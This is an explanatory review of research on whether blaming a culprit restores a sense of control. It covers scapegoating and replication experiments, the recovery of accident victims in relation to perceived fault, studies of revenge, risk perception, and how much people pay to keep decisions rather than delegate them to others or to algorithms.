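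| Stated cause of climate change | Group considered | Control over life | Guilt | Willingness to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Oil companies | 4.81 | 4.17 | 3.32 |
| Unknown | The Amish | 4.11 | 2.95 | 2.89 |
| Young Americans | Oil companies | 3.94 | 3.17 | 2.74 |
| Young Americans | The Amish | 4.92 | 4.25 | 3.57 |

When the cause was unknown, students who considered the plausible culprit felt more in control of their lives than those who considered the implausible one. The 0.7-point difference was fairly large (*d* of about 0.7) but only just statistically significant.

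When the article held young Americans responsible, the plausible culprit had the opposite effect. Students who considered oil companies felt less guilty, as the theory of guilt predicts, but they also felt less in control, by almost a full point. Rothschild and colleagues had tentatively predicted this. People who shift responsibility to someone else also give up the idea that they could have changed the outcome. The students who considered oil companies were also less willing to do anything about climate change.

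The plausible culprit also made students feel more guilty if they had read that the cause was unknown. Under the original theory, their guilt should not have changed. Rothschild and colleagues suggest that oil companies reminded these students of their own driving, or that the students felt guilty about not opposing the companies. Both explanations are possible, but they were proposed after the results were known.

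The study has a more basic weakness as a test of whether culprits help. Every student considered either a plausible culprit or an implausible one, so there was no comparison group without a culprit. Considering oil companies could have made students feel more in control, or a strange question about the Amish could have made them feel less in control. There was also no group given an impersonal explanation, such as a natural change in the climate. And students were asked how much oil companies or the Amish *contributed* to climate change, rather than how much they were to blame. Those who considered oil companies could have felt more in control because they had an explanation, without blaming anyone more.

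The study averaged 16 people per group and measured control and guilt with one question each. An experiment that small has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.5), and when it does find an effect, it tends to overestimate its size. The participants were students thinking about climate change, not people recruited as accident victims, so the study didn't test whether injured people recover better when someone else is at fault.

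The evidence on guilt is somewhat stronger because it includes later experiments. Keefer describes work from 2017 in which people learned that their own actions contributed to sweatshop labour. They reported feeling guilty unless they first had a chance to express outrage at the corporations that profited from it. In a follow-up, people expressed less outrage if they had first reflected on something virtuous they had done. A driver who blames the car may therefore be trying to feel less guilty, whether or not blaming it restores her sense of control.

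### Attempts to repeat the control experiments

Most attempts to replicate the wider theory have tested religion, superstition or conspiracy beliefs instead of blame. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018) is the most careful of these. It repeated Kay's experiment on belief in a controlling God, with Kay as one of the researchers. The result was worth checking because the original experiment had only nine people in each group. Hoogeveen and colleagues calculated that such an experiment would detect the effect only 12% or 17% of the time, depending on how large the effect really is.

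Researchers recruited 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States and committed to an analysis plan before collecting any data. Participants rated their belief in a controlling God from 1 to 7. In the Netherlands, those who recalled an uncontrolled event averaged 2.55, compared with 2.76 for those who recalled a controlled one. In the United States, the averages were 3.37 and 3.20, respectively. The Dutch results were about 5 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, and the American results were about 11 times as likely.

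But recalling uncontrolled events did not make people feel less in control of their lives. Participants had followed the instructions, and they rated the uncontrolled events as much less controllable than the controlled ones. Many of the events were minor good luck. One man wrote about a neighbour who had quietly paid for his and his wife's dinner, which gives little reason to turn to God for order. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against Kay's original finding but weaker evidence against the theory, which concerns people who feel a loss of control.

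Van Elk and Lodder, whose work Hoogeveen and colleagues discuss, tried several ways of lowering people's sense of control in seven experiments. They found none of the predicted effects on whether people saw patterns that weren't there, detected agents that didn't exist or believed in conspiracies. They also reanalysed the 55 studies that Landau, Kay and Whitson had combined in 2015. The original analysis found an average correlation of .24 (*d* of about 0.5) between threats to control and the search for order. Van Elk and Lodder argued that a probable coding error had hidden signs of publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than failed ones. Their corrected correlation was .19 (*d* of about 0.4), still clearly above zero.

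A correction for publication bias can only estimate how many failed experiments are missing, but some are eventually published. Czepluch, Jugert and Fritsche (2026) reported five previously unpublished studies in *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat*. They had expected people with less control to pay closer attention to the norms of their social groups and remember them better, but four studies gave no convincing evidence of this. The fifth tested whether such people instead distort what they learn about norms, and found no convincing evidence of that either.

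The results of Stojanov and colleagues are harder for the theory to explain, because their participants did sometimes feel less in control. In the first of six online experiments, people described a situation they had not controlled, a situation they had controlled completely, or their dinner the previous night. Those who recalled the uncontrolled situation averaged 2.64 on a four-point scale of control over their lives, compared with 2.96 for those who described their dinner, a medium-sized difference (*d* of about 0.6). Yet they believed slightly less in conspiracies, averaging 3.66 out of 7 compared with 3.99, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

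Stojanov and colleagues then tested several possible reasons why the predicted effect had not appeared. They tried a different method, asking participants to list ten situations they could not control, but it lowered perceived control only weakly. They left out the question about perceived control, in case being asked it was enough to restore a sense of control. They also replaced their general measure of conspiracy thinking with 15 specific theories. None of these changes produced the effect, and neither did two further experiments on the circumstances in which it seemed most likely to appear.

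These experiments are relevant to blame because a conspiracy theory supplies a powerful, malicious culprit, much like the political enemies in the 2010 studies. Still, people may find it easier to blame a company they already dislike than to start believing in a secret world government. Experiments that find no effect of losing control on conspiracy beliefs therefore don't rule out an effect on blame.

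### What the memory tasks change

Many of these experiments assume that remembering a loss of control makes people feel less control now. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption, first by classifying 627 descriptions that students had written for earlier experiments. Memories of low control were more often unpleasant than memories of high control, and they involved more failure and more emotion. They weren't always memories of helplessness, since about a third of the low-control group described trying to change the situation, and about a fifth described a situation that ended well.

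They then compared three common versions of the task in an experiment with 506 Polish adults. Participants recalled any event, a pleasant event or an unpleasant event, and within each version some recalled having control and others recalled lacking it. A separate group described a familiar walk, such as the way to work. The results were:

- **Any event:** Recalling a lack of control made people feel less control over their lives, but it also made them feel worse and left them more tired.
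- **Pleasant events:** Emotions were similar whether or not people had been in control, but so was their general sense of control. This is the version that Kay used.
- **Unpleasant events:** Recalling a lack of control lowered people's general sense of control, but they found the task tiring in either case. An unusually high number of those who had to recall an unpleasant event they had controlled dropped out, perhaps because they couldn't think of one.

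The version with unpleasant events also asked people to write three arguments, either that the future is uncontrollable or that they control their own future. Some of its effect may therefore come from people persuading themselves rather than from recalling the event.

Researchers usually check these tasks by asking how much control people had during the event they remembered. All three versions pass that check, since it only confirms that people remembered the right kind of event. Bukowski and colleagues argue that researchers should also ask how people feel afterwards.

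Their findings weaken the evidence on both sides. Failed replications that used pleasant memories may not have threatened anyone's control, and successful experiments that let people recall any event may have measured the effects of a bad mood. The problem does not apply directly to the scapegoating experiments, which threatened control by telling people that the cause of a harm was unknown. It could apply to the writing task in the second scapegoating experiment, although a general change in mood would not explain why each kind of writing worked against only one kind of threat.

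### People who feel less control in daily life

Surveys support the theory more consistently than experiments do. Hoogeveen and colleagues found that Americans who felt less control over their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God, but they found no such relationship in the Netherlands. They suggest that Dutch people may rely more on government or science. In the first two experiments by Stojanov and colleagues, people who felt more in control tended to believe less in conspiracies (a correlation of about -0.2), but changing people's sense of control had no effect on their beliefs.

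A correlation could arise in several ways. People might turn to a controlling God because they lack control, but they might also feel less control because they believe God decides everything. Poverty or illness might affect both their beliefs and their sense of control. The questions can also overlap, since someone who thinks a secret group runs the world has a straightforward reason to report little control over it.

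A large survey in New Zealand helps to show whether a loss of control comes before conspiracy belief or after it. In *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024) used annual answers from about 50,000 adults to compare each person's sense of control with that person's usual level. When people felt less control than usual, they tended to believe slightly more in conspiracies a year later. This fits the first half of the theory, that a loss of control makes people look for an agent behind events.

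The second half had less support. If believing in hidden culprits restores a sense of control, people who believed in them more than usual should have felt more control later, but they felt slightly less. Both effects were small, with standardised coefficients of about -0.04 and -0.05. Any brief relief could also have disappeared within a year, and the survey measured conspiracy belief with a single statement about whether official accounts of world events often hide the truth. Even so, the result counts against the idea that believing in a malicious culprit improves people's sense of control over the long term.

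### The evidence about blame itself

There seems to be no published direct replication of the scapegoating experiments. The closest is the second study by Rothschild and colleagues, which found more blame with a different culprit and a different account of the harm, but the same team ran it. *Could two negative emotions be a positive?* (Motro and Sullivan, 2017), a later paper co-written by one of the researchers on the enemy studies, extended that work to the new question of how anger at an enemy and anxiety about a threat together affect perceived control.

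Two small experiments support the claim that people blame more when a harm has no known cause. In the second, blame fell when students wrote about something they controlled, which gives some reason to think that people blame more because they feel less control. The hypothesis is reasonable, but given the record of similar experiments, the effect is probably smaller than it first appeared, if it exists.

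There is even less evidence that a culprit then restores control. The claim depends mainly on the fourth enemy study and on a comparison between about 32 students, half of whom were thinking about the Amish. Among students who had reason to feel responsible, the plausible culprit instead lowered perceived control. A similar effect could occur after an accident that breaks someone's hip, though that is very different from climate change. A pedestrian who thinks he should have looked before crossing might feel less guilty on learning that Keller was reading a message, but he might also feel that he could have done less to avoid being hit.

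## Do victims recover better when someone else is at fault?

In the scapegoating experiments, students answered questions about a threat to the planet. In most studies of people who had been badly hurt themselves, those who held someone else responsible recovered worse, but it is much less clear that blame was the reason.

### The paralysed accident victims

In 1977 the psychologists Ronnie Bulman and Camille Wortman interviewed 29 people paralysed in serious accidents. They asked each person what had caused the accident, whether anyone was to blame, and how happy they were now. A social worker and a nurse separately rated how well each patient was coping. According to Wellman's summary in *Coping with Misfortune*, patients who blamed someone else coped worse and patients who blamed themselves coped better.

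Bulman and Wortman explained this in terms of control. According to *Attributions Beliefs About Control and Adjustment to Breast Cancer* (1984), they reasoned that blaming oneself meant taking responsibility for the accident, which was a sign of regaining a sense of control. A man who broke his neck diving into a shallow river can tell himself that his own choices still decide what happens to him, while a man hit by a drunk driver has less reason to think so. If this is right, perceived control helps people, but they lose it when someone else is at fault.

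Another of the study's results doesn't fit this explanation well. Wellman reports that people who had been hurt while doing something they enjoyed coped better if they saw the accident as unavoidable. If coping depended on believing they could have acted differently, they should have coped worse. The ratings are also open to doubt, because hospital staff may find a patient who accepts responsibility easier to deal with than an angry one and mistake that for good coping.

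The sample was also very small. With 29 people, an observed correlation of .40 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .04 to .67.

### Road accident victims

In 1990 the psychologists Howard Tennen and Glenn Affleck reviewed 25 studies of people who had gone through illness, accidents and other misfortunes. They concluded that people who blamed someone else tended to have poorer emotional and physical health.

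Delahanty, Herberman and colleagues (1997), in *Acute and chronic distress and posttraumatic stress disorder*, measured distress in 130 victims of serious road accidents and a comparison group of 43 people two to three weeks after the accident, and again at 3, 6 and 12 months. At first, victims had more intrusive thoughts than the comparison group and were more likely to meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whoever was responsible. At 6 and 12 months, only those who held someone else responsible were still more distressed.

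But among the victims who held themselves responsible, those who relied more on self-blame to cope were more distressed, so this doesn't mean that self-blame is good for people. In 1979, Bulman, by then publishing as Janoff-Bulman, had suggested a way to reconcile such results. Blaming something one did ("I was driving too fast") leaves room to act differently next time, unlike blaming the kind of person one is.

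In *Effects of attribution of responsibility for motor vehicle accidents* (1999), Hickling, Blanchard and colleagues checked the finding in their own data on 158 survivors. Most of their participants were women recruited from outpatient care one to four months after the crash, whereas most of Delahanty's were men recruited from hospitals. Even so, among survivors with PTSD, those who blamed themselves had milder symptoms at the start and recovered faster over six months than those who blamed someone else.

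Passengers are a useful check because they rarely cause the crash. In *The Impact of Motor Vehicle Accidents on the Psychological Well-being*, Ho, Davidson and colleagues (2000) surveyed 221 drivers and 100 passengers in Queensland and found that, in both groups, those who blamed others were more distressed. However, an American study of 165 crash victims found that holding others responsible was a risk factor for PTSD only among drivers.

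### Victims who are paid whoever was at fault

Where injured people must prove that someone else was at fault to get compensation, blaming someone involves a legal dispute that may itself slow recovery. Several of the larger studies therefore come from the Australian state of Victoria, where a public insurer pays for treatment and lost income after a road injury, regardless of who caused the crash.

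The largest one to ask patients how well they had recovered is by Gabbe, Simpson and colleagues (2015), in *Association between perception of fault for the crash and function*. They had records on 2,605 patients admitted to hospital with orthopaedic injuries, such as broken bones. When each patient filed a claim, the insurer asked whether another person or organisation was at fault. The researchers compared the answer with the police report, and then with the patient's condition a year after the crash:

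| Patient's answer | Police report on the patient's vehicle | Patients with recovery data | Fully recovered | Anxious or depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else at fault | At fault | 1,026 | 24.0% | 38.4% |
| Someone else at fault | At fault | 169 | 13.6% | 47.6% |
| Nobody else at fault | Not at fault | 81 | 17.3% | 53.2% |
| Someone else at fault | Not at fault | 996 | 16.1% | 46.5% |

Patients who were not at fault by either account were 43% less likely to recover fully than those at fault by both, after adjustment for age, injuries, education and other differences. They were only 8% less likely to return to work.

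The best evidence that the belief itself matters comes from the 169 patients who blamed someone else when the police report did not. According to the police, their crashes were similar to those of the patients who recovered best, yet they were 48% less likely to recover fully. The police could have been wrong about some of these crashes.

Results for the 81 patients who blamed nobody else, although the police had cleared their vehicle, suggest that blaming others doesn't do all the damage. These patients had significantly more pain, anxiety and depression than the at-fault patients. They also had a lower rate of full recovery, though that difference could be due to chance. About a third of them had been passengers in cars, so simply being hurt in a crash they could have done nothing to prevent may be harmful.

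About a year after being injured, another 433 Victorian patients answered more detailed questions. Only 40% of their injuries had happened on the road. *Associations between compensable injury, perceived fault and pain and disability* (Giummarra, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that 30% of those who said they were not at fault had moderate to severe pain, compared with 21% of those who said they were at fault. That difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for demographics and injury severity, but people who held someone else at fault still reported poorer health and more disability, and said that pain interfered more with their daily lives.

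*Traumatic injury and perceived injustice* (Ioannou, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) measured how unfair the same 433 people felt their injury was. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 48, those who did not think they were at fault averaged 20.5, and those who did averaged 11.9 (*d* of about 0.7). Perceived injustice statistically accounted for much of the link between fault and disability. That result is partly circular, because half of the questions are about blame and unfairness. However, people who did not think they were at fault also scored higher on the other half, which asks how severe and irreparable the loss feels.

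Giummarra and colleagues also measured how confident people were that they could carry on with ordinary activities despite pain, which is close to perceived control. People who held someone else at fault were less confident. If having a culprit made people feel more in control, we would expect them to be more confident, although confidence about housework and pain is only one part of a sense of control.

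### Is it the blame?

People who are not at fault have different kinds of accidents from people who are. In the study by Gabbe and colleagues, about 35% of the patients who were not at fault by either account had been walking or cycling, compared with 7% of those at fault by both. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but could not adjust for factors they had not measured, such as how frightening the crash was.

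The type of injury can also distort the apparent link between blame and recovery. In *Does Blame Impede Health Recovery After Transport Accidents?*, Elbers, Collie and Akkermans (2015) examined the claims of 2,940 drivers in two-vehicle crashes in Victoria, Australia. Of those with whiplash, 71% held the other driver at fault, compared with 49% of those with bruises or grazes. A driver hit from behind is likely to have both whiplash and good reason to blame the other driver. After adjustment for whiplash and length of hospital stay, drivers who blamed the other driver still used about eight more health services in the following year, but the association was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.11). More visits to a physiotherapist might also mean that people were looking after themselves better, rather than recovering worse.

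Elbers and colleagues noted that 61% of the claimants blamed the other driver, although in two-vehicle crashes one might expect about half of drivers to do so. They suggest that people who blame themselves may feel they have no right to claim, even when the rules entitle them to. If so, studies of claimants are missing many people who blame themselves, and nobody knows how those people recovered. The higher percentage could also come from crashes in which each driver blamed the other.

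Seriously injured Victorians can still sue a person who was at fault, so some consult lawyers even under no-fault insurance. In Ioannou and colleagues' study, the 88 people who had consulted a lawyer averaged 29.1 on the injustice questionnaire, compared with 12.9 for everyone else. After adjustment, consulting a lawyer was associated with a 13-point difference, and not being at fault with only a 4-point difference. A legal dispute may make people feel more wronged, or people who already feel wronged may be more likely to consult a lawyer. Some may also exaggerate their symptoms because money depends on them.

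Anger is harder to classify. If being hit by a careless driver makes someone angry, and the anger keeps them from sleeping and doing their exercises, then blame does harm through anger, and adjusting for anger would hide a real effect. But a person who was quick to anger before the crash might blame more readily and recover more slowly, in which case blame itself could be harmless. The Victorian studies did not adjust for temperament before the injury.

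Distress may also cause blame. Someone still in pain after a year has a daily reason to think about who caused it. The studies of the 433 patients cannot rule this out, because they measured disability and feelings of injustice at the same time. The study by Gabbe and colleagues is less open to this problem, because the insurer recorded each patient's answer about fault when the claim was filed. Pain that came later cannot have affected that answer, though severe pain in the first weeks might have.

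Even if done perfectly, these studies would not quite test the popular claim that having a culprit is better than having none. Patients who said nobody else was at fault might have blamed themselves or no one, and the insurer's question did not separate the two. A fairer test would compare people hit by a careless driver with people who skidded on ice nobody could have foreseen.

### How many injured people blame anyone?

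Not every injured person looks for a culprit. The American research organisation RAND surveyed more than 17,000 adults and asked detailed questions of roughly 3,000 who had suffered a significant injury or illness in 2017. Ellen Bublick reports in Jotwell's *When Do Injured People Sue?* (2025) that only 26% of them held someone else responsible. About 7% sought compensation from that party and about 2% sued.

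Including illnesses lowers the average share of people who blame someone else. After motor-vehicle accidents, nearly two-thirds of people held someone else responsible. *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States*, an earlier RAND survey by Hensler, Marquis and colleagues (1991), also found that people hurt in motor-vehicle accidents were more likely than other injured people to blame someone. So people seem to blame others mainly when there is an obvious candidate, which fits the path model better than the idea that people have a general need for a culprit.

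The survey also gives some support to Elbers and colleagues' suspicion about who files claims. Only 29% of people injured or made ill at work applied for workers' compensation, which does not depend on fault. The most common reason the others gave for not applying was that it "wasn't anyone's fault".

### Does punishing the culprit help?

Having a culprit might be good for victims because it gives them someone to punish. People expect to enjoy punishing, and *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) tested whether they actually do enjoy it.

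In the first experiment, students played an investment game in groups of four. Everyone gained if all of them invested, but any one player could earn more by holding back. One player, actually a computer program, urged the others to cooperate and then stopped investing. It ended with $5.59, while the real participants averaged $2.51. Fifteen participants could then pay to fine other players, at 5 cents for every 15 cents taken away. Fourteen of them fined the player that had stopped investing, and nobody fined anyone else. Another 15 never heard about fines, and a third group of 15 predicted how they would feel if they could impose fines.

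On a seven-point mood scale, the punishers averaged 3.52 and those who couldn't punish averaged 4.79, a very large difference (*d* of about 1.2). The third group had predicted 4.53. Ten minutes later, the punishers were also thinking about the cheat more (4.33 out of 7, compared with 2.67). Carlsmith and colleagues think that punishing keeps the offence on people's minds, while those who can't punish decide it was not very important and move on. The statistical evidence for that step was marginal.

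A second experiment suggests that people's predictions are wrong mainly because they underestimate how well they would feel if they did nothing. The researchers described the game to 98 students and asked them to imagine their mood after being cheated. The students predicted 2.36 before they heard of any punishment, and 4.33 if they punished the cheat. Real players who never punished felt far better than 2.36, though the comparison is rough because it sets imagined games against real ones.

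The third experiment repeated the first and added a group who watched another player impose the fine. Punishers again felt worse than people without the option to punish (3.74 compared with 4.58). Those who watched averaged 4.33, and felt neither reliably better nor reliably worse than people in the group with no punishment. This modest result is relevant to victims who watch a court punish the offender.

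These were small groups, and the offence cost people only a few dollars. Another limitation is that the participants who felt better did not know they could take revenge, so they had not chosen to let the cheat off. Knowing that revenge is available may be unsettling whether or not one takes it. Other research points in the opposite direction. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* describes a 2008 study by Arlene Stillwell and colleagues in which people who did not take revenge after a provocation felt angrier.

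Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer (2014), in *Get the Message*, offer a possible explanation for the disagreement. Carlsmith's punishers never learned how the cheat reacted, and Funk and colleagues argue that this reaction is what matters. In one of their three experiments, described in Princeton University's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014), students solved word puzzles with a partner, again a computer, that did slightly less of the work and then tried to keep all the money. Students who cut the partner's pay received no reply, a reply in which the partner admitted being greedy but saw nothing wrong with it, or a reply in which the partner admitted being greedy and said it now understood what was wrong with that.

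Students found punishment satisfying only when they received the last reply. Those who received no reply or an unrepentant one were about as dissatisfied as students who had no opportunity to punish, so punishment without remorse neither helped nor hurt in this study. Carlsmith's results may differ partly because Carlsmith and colleagues asked about mood, while Funk and colleagues asked whether people were satisfied that justice had been done, which people can be even when they feel miserable.

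Participants also predicted their satisfaction accurately when they knew whether the offender would respond. Perhaps people who look forward to revenge are imagining an offender who is sorry.

In 2022, Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues compared messages from offenders that gave victims back some power with messages that expressed a change of heart. Both helped, but the change of heart helped more. If victims punish to regain control, the messages that restored their power should have helped more. Control alone therefore doesn't easily explain the result, although power over one offender is not the same as control over one's life.

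### What claimants say they want

People who sue give similar reasons. In a survey published in 1994 by the psychologist Charles Vincent and colleagues, 227 patients and relatives in Britain explained why they were taking legal action over medical care. Some wanted compensation. Others wanted to prevent the same thing from happening to someone else, find out how and why the injury had happened, or hold the staff or the hospital accountable. Fewer than 15% of those who had received an explanation thought it was satisfactory.

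Two years earlier, Gerald Hickson and colleagues had asked 127 families in Florida why they had sued after their babies were injured around the time of birth. About a quarter suspected a cover-up, and a fifth said they needed information. Another fifth wanted revenge or to protect others, which the researchers counted together.

Not all of this requires a culprit. A hospital can explain a faulty infusion pump and replace it without finding that anyone was careless. But acknowledgement has to come from someone. Elbers and colleagues cite interviews in which wanting the harm acknowledged was one motive for claiming, and they recommend that drivers who cause accidents offer a sincere apology. In a Dutch pilot project, trained mediators arranged meetings or letters between victims and offenders, and both groups rated the service highly. The participants were probably already willing to be in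 touch.

Claimants are also a small and unusual group, and what they say they want may not be what would help them. The pedestrian whose hip was broken by Maria Keller's car might want her blamed, feel satisfied when she admits that she was reading a message, and still be in pain a year later. Carlsmith and colleagues measured the first two reactions in a laboratory, within about ten minutes of a petty offence. The accident studies measured recovery over months, and Delahanty and colleagues did not begin until at least two weeks after the crash. If learning who was at fault gives an injured person a few days of relief, none of these studies would have detected it.

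## How much is being in control worth to people?

A driver and her passenger face much the same danger on the road, but many people feel safer driving than being driven. This is partly reasonable, because if a lorry drifts into their lane, the driver can steer away from it, while the passenger can only shout. The driver may also think that she drives better than she does. And even if she knew that her passenger was the safer driver, she might still prefer to drive. Only this last reason involves valuing control for its own sake, and it is hard to separate from the other two.

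### Voluntary risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from accident records how much danger Americans would accept in return for the benefits of a technology. He estimated the risk of death from various activities and compared it with their value in dollars. He concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

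Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed the same data and found little support for that number. The curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. When they left it out, the best-fitting curve showed involuntary risk rising with the sixth power of the benefit, while voluntary risk rose with a power of only 1.8. These curves cross, and the ratio between them changes about eighteenfold each time the benefit doubles.

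The points could also shift a lot depending on how benefits were measured. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, based on how much smaller the economy might be without it. Otway and Cohen showed that using the output of the utility companies instead would give about $100.

Even a reliable ratio would not have measured the value of control, because people don't always control the risks they choose. Someone who accepts a lift from a friend takes a voluntary risk but has no control over the car, while a nurse who has to drive to a night shift controls the car but has little choice about the trip. Starr's method put motor vehicles on the involuntary curve, although drivers have more control than almost anyone else exposed to the risks on that list.

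### Dread and the unknown

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people directly to rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as how new each hazard was and how well the people exposed to it could control it. Slovic described the results in a 1987 article. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and two dimensions summarised most of the pattern. Hazards high in *dread* seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they harm. Hazards high in *unknown risk* are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects.

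Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, with motor vehicles second. Experts ranked motor vehicles first and nuclear power twentieth.

This suggests why people might fear a machine they cannot influence, but control is only one part of dread. Hazards that people rate as uncontrollable also tend to be ones that could kill many people at once, so the ratings can't show how much fear a loss of control would cause by itself. The ratings are also averaged over many people, and Lennart Sjöberg, a critic of the approach, argued that the dimensions explain only about a fifth of the variation in how individuals rate risks.

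### The illusion of control

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported an experiment with a lottery. Office workers bought tickets for a dollar each. Some chose their own ticket, and the experimenter handed one to each of the others. Before the draw, the experimenter asked each person how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who were given a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, and those who chose one asked for $8.67. Choosing a ticket doesn't improve its chances, so Langer concluded that people were treating a game of luck as if it involved skill.

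A high selling price is weak evidence of that belief, though. People may dread selling a winning ticket more if they picked it themselves, or they may have picked one they liked. Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto paid people according to their choices and also asked them how likely they were to win. They found no illusion of control in either the choices or the estimates. So people may act as though they control chance mainly when a mistake loses them little money.

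Driving is different because skill does matter. In 1993, the psychologist Frank McKenna pointed out two possible reasons why drivers think they are less likely than others to crash. They may be optimistic about everything, or they may overestimate what they can do at the wheel. To separate the two, he asked people about their risk as drivers and as passengers. General optimism should make people feel safer than average in either seat, but they felt that way only when they were driving. Their belief that they were safer also varied with how much control a driver would have in each type of accident.

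This is good evidence against general optimism but weaker evidence of an illusion, because a good driver with accurate beliefs would give the same answers. She is safer than average when she drives and faces average risk as a passenger in someone else's car. The error is visible only when the group's answers are taken together, since most drivers can't be safer than the typical driver.

Feeling in control may also lead people to take more risks. In a later experiment, Mark Horswill and McKenna showed people videos filmed from a moving car. Those who imagined they were driving preferred higher speeds than those who imagined they were passengers.

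### The price of deciding for oneself

Economists measure the value of control by what people give up to keep it. Suppose a successful decision wins a prize of V. A person who decides alone succeeds with probability p, and someone she could delegate to succeeds with probability q. She can expect pV if she decides and qV if she delegates. When q is greater than p, deciding for herself therefore has an expected cost of

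(q − p)V.

A person's *control premium* is the expected money she knowingly gives up to make a decision herself. Suppose Keller can win $100 by picking the faster of two routes. She picks correctly 60% of the time, and a navigation app does so 80% of the time. If she picks, she can expect $60 instead of $80, so she gives up $20. But if she thinks she is right 70% of the time, she believes she is giving up only $10. The other $10 is the cost of her overconfidence and doesn't measure how much she values control. An experimenter who watched her choose but never asked about her beliefs would put her control premium at $20, twice its actual size.

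In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) first asked participants to estimate how likely they and a partner were to answer quiz questions correctly, then had them choose which of the two to bet on. Based on those estimates, betting on themselves would have maximized their expected earnings in 56.4% of choices, but they bet on themselves in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

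Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) described the procedure in a working paper with the same title. Participants saw each logic question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would later answer it correctly. They could earn more by giving honest estimates, and they didn't yet know they would be betting. They then saw pairs of their own estimates, without the questions, and chose which answer would decide whether they won $20. Someone who had estimated 55% for herself and 60% for her partner, and then bet on herself, was giving up $1 in expected winnings by her own estimates.

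Of the 83 people who had an opportunity to do something like this, 26 did it at least once. They rarely paid much, and almost everyone chose the better bet when the two estimates were more than 20 percentage points apart. People also differed widely from the average. On the stricter of two calculations, 18 of the 69 people whose choices were consistent enough to analyse paid for control, and they would have given up about $3 on average. Another 45 paid nothing, and six paid to avoid depending on themselves.

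The size of the effect also depends on how the choice is presented. In the working paper, people who saw their own estimates bet on themselves in 59.9% of choices, only slightly more than the 56.3% that would have earned them the most. Another 22 people saw the questions but never made estimates, and they bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing the estimates as percentages made an unprofitable choice look foolish. But seeing the questions as they chose may also have made the second group more confident in their own answers, which can't be tested because they gave no estimates.

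In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value making a decision themselves. Each participant could make a decision or delegate it to another person, and she stated the least favourable terms on which she would delegate. On those terms, she should have been indifferent between the two options. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes, and the researchers later asked her to value both gambles with no decision attached. If she valued the gamble from delegating more highly, keeping the decision must have been worth the difference to her. This was true of a large majority of participants. Overconfidence can't easily explain the result, because the odds did not depend on anyone's skill.

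### Paying to avoid a better algorithm

In those two experiments, participants who didn't decide for themselves left the decision to another person. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used computer algorithms instead. Its 50 participants chose between pairs of coloured shapes, one of which supposedly led to a better outcome, but the outcomes were random, so everyone was right half the time. A correct choice won £10 in some rounds and avoided a £10 loss in others.

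After 120 rounds of practice, participants could let an algorithm choose for them. Each round had a different algorithm, and participants could see its success rate and fee. Delegating was the better option in half of the rounds, but participants delegated in only 29%. They kept control in almost half of the rounds when they should have delegated, but delegated in only about 5% of the rounds when they should have kept control.

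A person who cared only about money would have been indifferent when the algorithm's choice was worth £5 after the fee, the same as her own. The average participant was indifferent only when it was worth £8.15, which makes the control premium £3.15. People rated their own accuracy slightly too high, at 57% on average. After the researchers corrected for this, the premium was £2.50 when people could win money and £3.53 when they could lose it. People were no more willing to hand over decisions when they could lose money than when they could win it, even though doing so could have let them avoid blame for a loss.

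These premiums are much larger than those in the quiz experiment, but there are reasons to doubt their exact size. The researchers asked about accuracy only once, at the end, and people may have felt surer about some pairs of shapes than others. The instructions had also told people to look for a rule, "if any", and those who thought they had spotted one had reason to choose for themselves. People typically lost about £0.70 a round, which is less than the premium because keeping control cost nothing in many rounds.

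Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that participants knowingly paid for control, because on average they estimated accurately how often they had made the right decision about delegating. But individuals' estimates matched their actual decisions much less closely (correlations of 0.27 and 0.38), so some people probably paid for control without realising it.

The design also included no human adviser, so it can't distinguish a wish to decide for oneself from a dislike of algorithms. The quiz experiment suggests that at least some of the reluctance would remain if a person replaced the algorithm. Whether people will accept an algorithm they can adjust is a separate question.

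### Why people pay

A control premium shows that people give up money to decide for themselves, but not why. One possible motive is *reactance*, the urge to resist when someone restricts one's freedom. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests another, that people want to have had a hand in their own outcome. It also cites research in which people disliked having others affect their earnings. These motives lead to different predictions. Someone who only objects to interference should be happy to let a coin toss decide, but someone who wants a hand in the outcome should not.

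Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, add that people may want to learn from their choices, even bad ones, or may enjoy choosing. Planning a holiday, for example, is part of the fun. But they also note that some people find certain decisions unpleasant and would rather leave them to someone else or to an algorithm. A driver who hates motorways might pay to hand over the driving. The six people in the quiz experiment who bet against themselves at a cost may have had a similar preference, but because there were only six, they could also have just been careless.

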